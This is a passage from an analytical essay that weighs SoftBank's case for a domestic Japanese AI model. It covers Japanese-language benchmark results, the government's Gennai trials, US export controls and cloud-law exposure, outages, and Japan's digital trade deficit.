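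American models score highest on Artificial Analysis' *Japanese Language*, an independent index of reasoning in Japanese. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview leads with 94, followed by another Gemini and several versions of Claude Opus at about 93. The top scores are now so close that the index hardly distinguishes between the leaders, and it doesn't test knowledge of Japanese business customs. Still, these results make it hard to argue that foreign models struggle with the language itself.

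The Swallow leaderboard would be the natural place to compare SoftBank's models with these. It includes GPT-5.4 and LLM-jp-4, and it has a separate test of Japan-specific knowledge, JamC-QA. But the newest Sarashina it lists is version 2.2, from March 2025, with at most 3 billion parameters. It doesn't include Sarashina3 mini or NTT's tsuzumi 2. The project tests closed models from OpenAI, so it should in principle be able to test a closed model from SoftBank.

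### What Japanese text adds

The best evidence for SoftBank's claim comes from *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026). Takase and Honda, of the Japanese internet company CyberAgent, ran a range of open-weight models through five Japanese tests. Two of the tests, one of school mathematics and one of hard academic questions, are translated and have little to do with Japan. The other three test knowledge of Japan. The scores below are percentages for six of the models.

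| Model | Origin | Mathematics (MGSM) | Academic questions (MMLU-ProX) | Japan: NIILC | Japan: JMMLU subset | Japan: JAQKET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina2.2, 3B | From scratch | 60.4 | 30.2 | 52.0 | 81.9 | 68.2 |
| LLM-jp-3.1, 13B | From scratch | 66.0 | 28.5 | 51.2 | 80.8 | 69.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Foreign | 53.2 | 28.7 | 30.7 | 71.6 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 Swallow, 8B | Adapted from Llama | 60.0 | 36.2 | 58.3 | 85.7 | 65.5 |
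| Qwen2.5, 32B | Foreign | 76.0 | 61.2 | 26.8 | 84.3 | 49.9 |
| ABEJA-Qwen2.5, 32B | Adapted from Qwen | 32.8 | 58.1 | 42.5 | 90.9 | 70.5 |

Sarashina beats a Qwen model about ten times its size by wide margins on two of the three tests about Japan. This is good support for the modest version of SoftBank's claim, that Sarashina handles Japanese matters well, but evidence from another model counts against the claim that *only* a homegrown model can handle them well. The Swallow version of Meta's Llama, a foreign model with extra Japanese training, beats Sarashina on two of the three knowledge tests and comes close on the third, though the comparison is uneven because Swallow has more than twice as many parameters. Qwen is also well ahead of Sarashina in mathematics and scores twice as high on the academic questions.

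SoftBank is right that many foreign models do worse in Japanese than in English. Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, solved 96.0% of the school mathematics problems in English and 75.6% of the same problems in Japanese. But Sarashina also did better in English, scoring 76.0% compared with 60.4% in Japanese. LLM-jp was the exception, scoring 57.2% in English and 66.0% in Japanese.

Takase and Honda then compared scores with the cost of training, which they measured as a model's parameters multiplied by the number of tokens it learned from. For knowledge of Japan, the scores roughly followed this line:

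score ≈ a + b × log(training spent on Japanese text)

For mathematics and academic questions, the line had the same shape but depended on total training across all languages. Saito and colleagues found a similar split when they compared 35 models in December 2024. In their results, training on Japanese text helped with questions about Japan and with translation between English and Japanese, but wasn't needed for better arithmetic or code.

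Because the relation is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in Japanese training adds about the same number of points. The relation also means that a foreign model can know a lot about Japan without specialising in it. Suppose a Japanese developer spends one unit of training entirely on Japanese text, and a foreign developer spends a hundred units, 2% of them on Japanese. The foreign model has had twice as much Japanese training. This may be why very large foreign models do well in Japanese, though Takase and Honda tested nothing above 32 billion parameters and the pattern may not hold for larger models. Their line for Japanese knowledge also explains only a little over half of the variation between models, which came from different developers with different methods.

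### From scratch or adapted

Takase and Honda conclude that adapting a foreign model has no cost advantage over training from scratch, because a given amount of Japanese training gives a model about the same knowledge of Japan either way. But this leaves out Llama's earlier training, which Meta has already paid for. For the same Japanese budget, a company that adapts Llama gets the same knowledge of Japan and also gets Llama's mathematical and reasoning abilities, which a from-scratch developer would have to pay for. On this evidence, the case for building from scratch rests mainly on independence and control of the training data.

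Adapting an existing model to Japanese can weaken its other abilities, so a developer that skips the first stage of training still needs skilled engineers. The Swallow Project adapted a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with little damage, raising its average Japanese score by 5.8 points while its English score fell by only 0.2. ABEJA's version of Qwen gained on every test of Japanese knowledge, but its score on mathematics in Japanese dropped from 76.0% to 32.8%.

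The kind of Japanese training matters too. *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (2025) tested models on *yokai*, the supernatural creatures of Japanese folklore. Japanese-centred models did better than other models with similar scores on Japanese MT-Bench, a general test that did not capture this difference. The gain seemed to come more from further training a strong English-centred model on Japanese documents than from the later tuning that teaches a model how to answer. The questions may draw on Wikipedia articles that the models had already seen, which makes the exact scores less reliable.

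Translated text is a poor substitute for original Japanese text in training, at least for models that match images with captions. In *WAON* (2025), training on captions translated from English lowered a model's score on Japanese culture from 87.8% to 76.8%, while training on original Japanese captions raised it to 95.1%. The original captions mentioned Japanese cultural concepts five to twelve times as often as the translated ones. If the same is true of language models, a foreign developer could get much of the benefit by collecting more original Japanese text, and a Japanese developer could lose it by relying on translations.

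### Trials with users

Users notice things benchmarks miss, such as whether a draft letter sounds right. SoftBank employees gave Sarashina mini "tough" first reviews, which are easy to believe because a company has little reason to invent a bad start. The later improvement is harder to judge, because the employees knew which model they were using and Tamba doesn't say how many would now choose Sarashina mini over ChatGPT.

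The Digital Agency's trial on Gennai has a better design. According to its selection notice, the agency first gave each applicant a live online test, in which the company saw 50 questions for the first time and ran them through its model while officials watched. One sample question is about the main contents of the 2018 "Tokyo Digital Security Treaty", which does not exist, to test whether the model will make something up. Another covers the grammar of *zō wa hana ga nagai* ("an elephant has a long trunk"), a standard puzzle about the particles *wa* and *ga*. Companies received different questions at random and the notice gives no scores, so passing shows that a model met the agency's standard but not how it ranked.

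Five of the seven models that passed in March have had contracts since May: Sarashina3 mini, tsuzumi 2, NEC's cotomi v3, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and PLaMo 2.0 Prime. According to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*, the agency chose three of the five (tsuzumi 2, Takane and PLaMo) to run on SAKURA Cloud, the only Japanese-developed service in the shared Government Cloud.

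SoftBank's model, Sarashina3 mini, is not one of the three. In September the Digital Agency still planned to try all five in some ministries, but it did not say where Sarashina3 mini would run. The application rules required every model to work on the Government Cloud. If the agency has kept to them, Sarashina3 mini must either run on a foreign company's part of that cloud or join the others on SAKURA later. SoftBank sells the model as sovereign, so a foreign cloud would be an odd choice.

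The agency scheduled several rounds of blind comparison for September to November 2026. Officials see answers from different models in random order, without the models' names, and pick the one they prefer. They compare the domestic models with the foreign ones already on Gennai. In May, according to the Digital Agency, these were Amazon's Nova Lite and three versions of Anthropic's Claude: Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. The notice describes the comparisons together with the three models on SAKURA Cloud, so Sarashina3 mini may not be included.

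Hiding the names removes the main weakness of SoftBank's internal trial, but the agency's trial has other problems. A win over Nova Lite, a small and cheap model, would mean much less than a win over Sonnet 4.6, so the agency would need to report the results against each opponent separately. Preference is also different from accuracy, since an official may well prefer a fluent answer that cites the wrong article of a law. eWEEK's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* (2026) notes that the agency has not published the number of participants, the mix of tasks or its method for counting errors. The results may also be out of date when the trial ends, since Preferred Networks has already replaced PLaMo 2.0 Prime.

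The agency promised a summary of the results for winter 2026. It says it will choose models on performance whatever their origin, but it also planned a call in November for domestic models to buy in fiscal 2027. A contract from that call would show that a model was good enough to buy, and perhaps the best of the Japanese applicants, but not that it had beaten Claude.

日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026) reports on a survey that 6,439 officials answered in August and September. Of those who used Gennai at least once a week, 71.7% were satisfied, and the agency estimated an average saving of 1.83 hours a week. The platform's chat tool relied on Claude and Nova, so foreign models' Japanese is probably good enough for a lot of government office work. However, the survey covers the whole platform, including PLaMo's translation tool, and regular users are the most likely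 to be satisfied.

### Whose guardrails?

*The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness* (2026), a study of models in Arabic, Japanese and Chinese, separates cultural knowledge from cultural values and norms. The Japanese scores above are nearly all about knowledge, such as the size of a paperback. Tamba's argument that guardrails must fit the country is about norms and law, and there is much less evidence on those.

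Some evidence suggests that models learn disproportionately from foreign material. Takase and Honda had several open-weight models generate 100,000 random passages each, then used the passages' languages to estimate what the models had trained on. English made up a far larger share of the output than of the web, where it accounts for about 40%. They also cite earlier research showing that MMLU, a standard academic test, favours Western subjects such as US history and US law. Such a model may well make more mistakes about Japanese law or manners, but neither finding measures how often this happens.

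Some Japanese tests come closer. Weights & Biases' *Nejumi LLM Leaderboard3* includes JCommonsenseMorality, which tests everyday moral judgements, and JBBQ, which tests social bias. These can show whether a model chooses the answer the test's makers expected, but not what it will say to an angry customer or whether the test makers' expectations are widely shared in Japan.

SB Intuitions began joint research on this in February 2026 with the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), a state research agency. According to NICT (2026), one part will adjust models to human values and develop ways to measure their safety. The other will build guardrails that detect inappropriate expressions in a user's input or a model's output so that the system can block them. NICT contributes language data and its experience with such filters, and SB Intuitions trains the models.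 The announcement describes plans but includes no measurements. NICT has also built a 208-billion-parameter model from scratch. Its summary, *世界最大級の高品質な日本語データを用いた日本文化、アイデンティティーに忠実なLLMの構築*, describes the model as faithful to Japanese culture and identity but doesn't explain how anyone could check this.

If the guardrail research succeeds, it may weaken SoftBank's argument, because a filter on a model's inputs and outputs doesn't depend on who trained the model. A company could put a Japanese filter around ChatGPT as easily as around Sarashina.

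It is also unclear whose norms a Japanese model should follow. The live test for Gennai had a category on Japanese values, history and the government's official views, with a fairly harmless sample question about the Meiji Restoration of 1868. A ministry has good reason to want a model that states official positions correctly, but a Japanese newspaper or university might prefer one that is readier to question them. The Digital Agency plans to check the models it tries in fiscal 2026, including domestic ones, for bias towards particular values. If it publishes the results, readers could at last compare Sarashina's guardrails with Claude's.

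## Does domestic AI make Japan less dependent?

Suppose a Japanese city office uses Sarashina to draft letters about nursing care. It buys the model on Cloud PF Type A, the cloud service SoftBank sells to companies and local governments. When a clerk pastes in a resident's record, the record stays in a SoftBank building in Japan and a Japanese model writes the letter, but several layers of the technology underneath are American.

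| Layer | Who supplies it | Japanese? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, almost certainly | No |
| Cloud software | Oracle | No |
| Building and power | SoftBank's data centres, on the Japanese grid | Yes, though the grid burns a lot of imported fuel |
| Operators | SoftBank | Yes |
| Model | SB Intuitions | Yes |
| Data | The city | Yes |
| Governing law | Japan, plus the United States where its law covers Oracle and Nvidia | Partly |

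SB Intuitions develops Sarashina on Nvidia chips, but SoftBank hasn't named the chips that run it on this service. The cloud software is Oracle Alloy, a package that lets another company run Oracle's cloud as its own. SoftBank opened the service in eastern Japan in April 2026 and planned to add data centres in western Japan from October. It offers more than 200 Oracle services through Alloy and says it keeps control over data and operations.

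SoftBank has a stricter standard for its own network. In an article on AI agents that would adjust mobile base stations, it argues that a carrier can't depend on outside systems for such work. It has good reasons, since a vendor might change its policies, confidential logs might leak, or an attacker might take over an agent and alter the base stations. SoftBank therefore plans to run its telecoms model on Infrinia AI Cloud OS, its own infrastructure software, and says that managing every layer in-house is the only way to "completely eliminate any dependence on external environments." Yet it uses Nvidia's software to anonymise the logs and generate artificial training data.

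The city's service falls short of that standard because its cloud software is Oracle's. SoftBank could reasonably reply that a city using AI to draft letters runs a smaller risk than a carrier using it to control a network, and that Oracle's services are available now.

### What American law can reach

US export controls still apply to American technology after it leaves the country, and they cover many chips that factories in Taiwan make to American designs. Washington could therefore stop Nvidia from shipping processors to SoftBank, or Oracle from sending software updates, but it couldn't delete Sarashina from a server in Japan or give orders to SoftBank's operators. Export rules also generally exempt published software, so they are poorly suited to recalling an open-weight model.

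They work much better against a hosted model. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two newest Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the order covered foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying. Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026) reports that the company called the order disproportionate. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls and advises companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

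Data falls under a different law, the CLOUD Act of 2018, which requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control," wherever they store it. Investigators still need a warrant or similar legal process. For the city office, the important word is "control." If only SoftBank holds the encryption keys and Oracle's engineers can't log in, Oracle has little to hand over. If Oracle can open the records remotely while fixing a fault, the building's location gives much less protection. The city should ask SoftBank who holds the keys and who can log in, and put the answers in the contract. Using a Japanese model doesn't affect this, since the law concerns whoever can get at the data.

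### Nvidia's chips

SB Intuitions' *SoftBank Corp. Launches AI Computing Platform Powered by NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* (2025) describes the newest machine the company uses to develop Sarashina. SoftBank started it on 22 December 2025 with 1,224 Nvidia Blackwell processors and plans to expand it to over 4,000. At that size it should reach 10.6 exaflops, or 10.6 billion billion calculations a second. SoftBank has also planned two large data centres, at Tomakomai in Hokkaido and in a former Sharp display factory at Sakai in Osaka. The centres add Japanese land, buildings and operators, but their processors must still come from abroad.

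Noetra will depend on Nvidia even more heavily. Its planned data centre will use about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin processors, the generation after Blackwell, and construction should start in April 2027, according to Noetra. In his analysis for IDC, Kato calls the arrangement "a sovereignty built on dependence," because Japan leaves the computing to Nvidia while trying to keep ownership of its factory data and the models built from it. He places the result somewhere between independence and subordination, and warns that using Nvidia's technology could deepen the dependence. Fanuc, Yaskawa and other robot makers will rely on Nvidia for more than chips, because they have already committed to building on its open models, Cosmos and Isaac GR00T.

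Owning the data and the model still helps, because a company that owns neither has to start again when its supplier leaves. Engineers can move a finished model to another maker's processors, with some work and perhaps some loss of speed, and the factory data will still be useful after today's chips are scrapped. Miyakawa makes a similar argument in Noetra's launch announcement, where he calls the data held by Japanese industry a key source of competitive strength.

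Losing access to future chips would also do harm more slowly than losing a hosted model. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, users lost it that day. If Nvidia stopped selling to Japan, SoftBank's existing processors would keep handling the city's requests, probably for years. SoftBank couldn't expand, and would gradually run short of spare parts and fall behind, but it would have time to look for another supplier. An installed copy of Oracle's software should also keep working, but without security updates it would become unsafe within months.

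This distinction favours SoftBank for models already in use but helps much less with the next one. Noetra doesn't yet have its processors, so a cut-off before the planned opening in June 2028 could leave it with a building but no computer. Sarashina has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since the teacher argument depends on SoftBank continuing to train new models.

The government is also trying to reduce Japan's dependence on foreign chips. JIPDEC's *令和 8 年度 経済産業省デジタル関連施策について* (2026), an account of a seminar on the economy ministry's digital policies, describes a plan to provide more than ¥10 trillion in support for AI and semiconductors over the seven years to fiscal 2030. But 内閣府 (2026), a Cabinet Office paper, finds that Japanese chipmakers currently have no strong advantage in the advanced processors that AI needs. Japan does sell equipment to the factories that make these processors,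 which gives it some bargaining power.

### When services have stopped

On 16 July 2026, the day Noetra launched its research, customers had trouble paying in shops with PayPay, SoftBank's smartphone payment service. PayPay had 75 million registered users by August, according to ケータイ Watch's *PayPay、登録者数7500万人を突破* (2026). ケータイ Watch's *PayPayの障害はAWSが原因、決済は「オフライン支払いモード」を* (2026) reported that the fault was at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the American cloud provider, and that users were advised to switch to PayPay's offline mode.

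The outage was a technical failure, not a decision to cut Japan off. Classmethod's *Confirming from the Logs That a CloudFront VPC Origin Outage* (2026) relays Amazon's explanation that part of its content delivery network had reached an internal limit and then failed to load new routing instructions. The outage lasted from 16:45 to 20:18. Classmethod's *I Tried Bypassing a CloudFront VPC Origin Failure Using Inter-Region VPC Peering* (2026) describes a remedy that relied on a connection to America. An engineer sent the traffic through a data centre in Virginia and had a service running again by 18:42.

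An earlier failure shows that putting the servers in Japan isn't enough. In 2021, several networking devices failed at Amazon's Tokyo data centres, disrupting a mobile carrier, online brokerages and check-in at the airline ANA for six hours, according to BusinessLIVE's *Japan probes Amazon Web Services after outage shuts down services* (2021). Japanese operators have failures too. SoftBank's mobile network went down for more than four hours in December 2018 because a certificate had expired in software from Ericsson, its Swedish supplier.

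Keeping everything in one country can even add to the risk. Drones hit Amazon's data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. After six months of repairs, Amazon said it couldn't recover some of the data (梅林, 2026, *ドローン攻撃を受けたAWS中東データセンター、半年の復旧作業の末に「一部データは回復不能」*). Japan faces the risk of earthquakes as well as war. SoftBank's plan to run Cloud PF Type A in both the east and the west of the country is a sensible precaution if customers pay to keep copies in both.

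Restrictions on models are closer to what Tamba had in mind. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking. Most companies in both Japan and America couldn't use it. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the June order was the first government intervention that led a developer to suspend general access to a model.

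| Incident | Would a Japanese model have prevented the loss? | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Tokyo, 2021 | No | A second site or provider |
| AWS in the Gulf, March 2026 | No | Copies of the data elsewhere |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No, since no Japanese model had its abilities | Admission to Anthropic's programme |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Partly, for work that a Japanese model can do | Any adequate model already running in Japan |
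| PayPay, July 2026 | No | A second route, or the offline mode |

Only the June order resembles Tamba's 2025 warning, and he deserves credit for it, because many people would then have thought it far-fetched that Washington might cut off its allies' access to a commercial AI model overnight. The practical damage was probably small, however. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, three days before the order, so few businesses can have relied on it yet, and it was back by early July. Gennai used older Claude models that the order didn't name. A similar order against those models would have been much more serious, because some 180,000 officials had access to Gennai by then.

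### The digital trade deficit

Tamba's other economic argument was that domestic AI would keep money in Japan. Kugo (2026), in *国際収支統計が映す近年の日本経済の特徴*, calculated from the official balance of payments that the country's digital deficit was ¥6.7 trillion in 2025, slightly less than the year before. Suzuki (2026), in *過去最高を記録した経常黒字の実体*, put the 2014 deficit at ¥2.1 trillion. Both add up several categories of services trade, because the official statistics have no separate line for "digital."

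AI affects only part of this deficit. Professional and management consulting accounts for ¥2.5 trillion of it, and Suzuki explains that this category includes online advertising, which has driven most of its growth. Copyright fees are another large part. Sarashina can't replace an advertisement on Google or a subscription to a film service. Fees for foreign AI fall mainly under telecommunications, computer and information services, which had a deficit of ¥2.4 trillion, a little over a third of the total. That category also includes ordinary software and cloud storage.

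Japan earned ¥2.2 trillion from abroad in that category, so it must have paid out about ¥4.6 trillion. If Japanese models and clouds replaced a tenth of those payments, which would be a remarkable success, Japan would save roughly ¥460 billion a year, or about 7% of the digital deficit.

SoftBank can fairly say that AI's share will grow. Nitta and Tanabe (2026) find in *エージェント化が迫る AI コストの二極化*, a Daiwa Institute of Research report, that developers increasingly charge by use for their strongest models and for automating work. The 2025 *Digital Economy Report* from the economy ministry (経済産業省) projected a digital deficit of ¥18 trillion by 2035, or ¥28 trillion in the pessimistic case, according to 环球网 (2025). These scenarios come from the ministry's own model, and the slight fall in the deficit in 2025 doesn't fit them well, although one year is weak evidence. Suzuki is less certain about the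 direction, because AI fees will add to the deficit but AI may also reduce what companies spend on other foreign software.

The ministry's explanation of the deficit also supports SoftBank's case. According to JIPDEC's *デジタル経済レポートから読み解く日本の産業危機からの生き残り戦略* (2025), Japanese IT companies mostly sell their engineers' time, so they have to hire more people to earn more. Foreign companies own the software, cloud computing and advertising platforms, which can serve another customer at little extra cost. Selling a foundation model works the same way, and Japan has few businesses that do.

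But building it sends money abroad too. *令和8年度ＡＩ関連予算について*, the Cabinet Office's budget summary, puts the government's AI spending for fiscal 2026 at ¥502.7 billion, of which ¥387.3 billion is for Noetra. Kato thinks most of this first-year money will go on infrastructure. *AI boosted US economy by basically zero in 2025*, a Tom's Hardware article, reports that computing components, mostly from overseas, make up as much as three quarters of the cost of an AI data centre in the United States. At that rate, up to ¥290 billion of Noetra's first-year money could leave Japan. This is a ceiling, since some of the money will pay Japanese engineers, and Noetra won't buy a new data centre every year. Still, it is more than half of the annual saving calculated above.

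These purchases won't appear in the digital deficit, because chips are goods and the digital deficit counts services. Japan could therefore report a smaller digital deficit while spending just as much abroad. Kugo already finds that equipment for AI investment led the growth in the volume of Japan's imports in 2025. Suzuki describes a similar effect with data centres. When a Japanese customer pays a foreign company's subsidiary in Japan, the fee drops out of the digital deficit, but the subsidiary's profits and royalties may still go abroad under another heading. Cloud PF Type A partly fits this pattern, since SoftBank presumably pays Oracle for its software.

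### Keeping several models

The government's definition of sovereignty requires less of Japanese companies than SoftBank's does. In slides presented to a study group on local government in September 2026, the Digital Agency defines AI sovereignty as autonomy, substitutability and resistance to cut-off in each layer of AI, from data and computing to models and operation. This means Japan should be able to make its own choices, replace any supplier and keep going if one stops. From fiscal 2027, the agency wants to develop a platform that selects a Japanese or foreign model for each task and can switch to another when a provider fails or withdraws.

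Mizuho Bank's study *テクノロジーで切り拓く日本産業2040* (2026) uses a much stricter definition, under which a country must develop and run its computing, data and models without depending on anyone else. Japan fails that test as long as it buys from Nvidia, and nearly every other country would fail it too. The government's definition is more useful because an office can act on it. The city in the example could keep a second model ready and practise switching to it, though it would find Oracle's cloud much harder to replace.

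SoftBank's best answer is that spare models help only if they don't all fail together. Gennai's chat tool relied on Claude and Amazon's Nova, so one order from Washington could in principle have removed both. Adding a Japanese model protects against that, even if it is somewhat worse. This is probably the best security argument for domestic AI, and the government seems to agree, since it plans to buy Japanese models. But this protection requires only one or two competent Japanese models, which need not include SoftBank's or have a trillion parameters. Gennai already has five Japanese models on trial.

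Switching models is also difficult. Yoshida (2026), in *ソブリンAI実現に向けて再び立ちはだかる「旧来の課題」*, argues that the ability to change models matters more than the choice of model, but observes that companies become tied to one as they tune their instructions and connect their other systems to it. He works for Cloudera, which sells software for moving data between clouds, so he has a commercial interest in promoting the ability to switch. His description of the problem is still convincing, and it applies equally to a company that builds its systems around Sarashina.

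A foreign open-weight model running in Japan would give the city much of the same protection for less money, and it would have kept working through the June order. SoftBank can repeat its worry about the next version, and add that many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, which could be awkward for a ministry or a phone company. In the article on its network, SoftBank also argues that a company can fully audit a model only if it controls every stage from the base model onwards. That is a serious concern when an AI can reconfigure base stations, but much less important for a letter about nursing care, which a clerk reads before posting.

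Some security specialists think people worry too much about where a model comes from. Nakamoto, who heads the Japanese firm VLC Security Lab, told Murata (2026), in *「どの国のモデルか」は本質ではない*, that the real problem is attackers' easy access to AI with weak or missing safeguards, whichever country made it. He recommended strong login checks, prompt fixes for software flaws and log monitoring. He was talking about criminals who use Chinese models, not about which model a city should buy, so SoftBank can agree with him and still argue that nationality matters for supply. Washington could order an American developer to cut off its foreign customers, while a Japanese developer answers to Tokyo. The city office has to plan for both attacks and a loss of supply, but weak passwords are more likely to cause its next security incident or outage.
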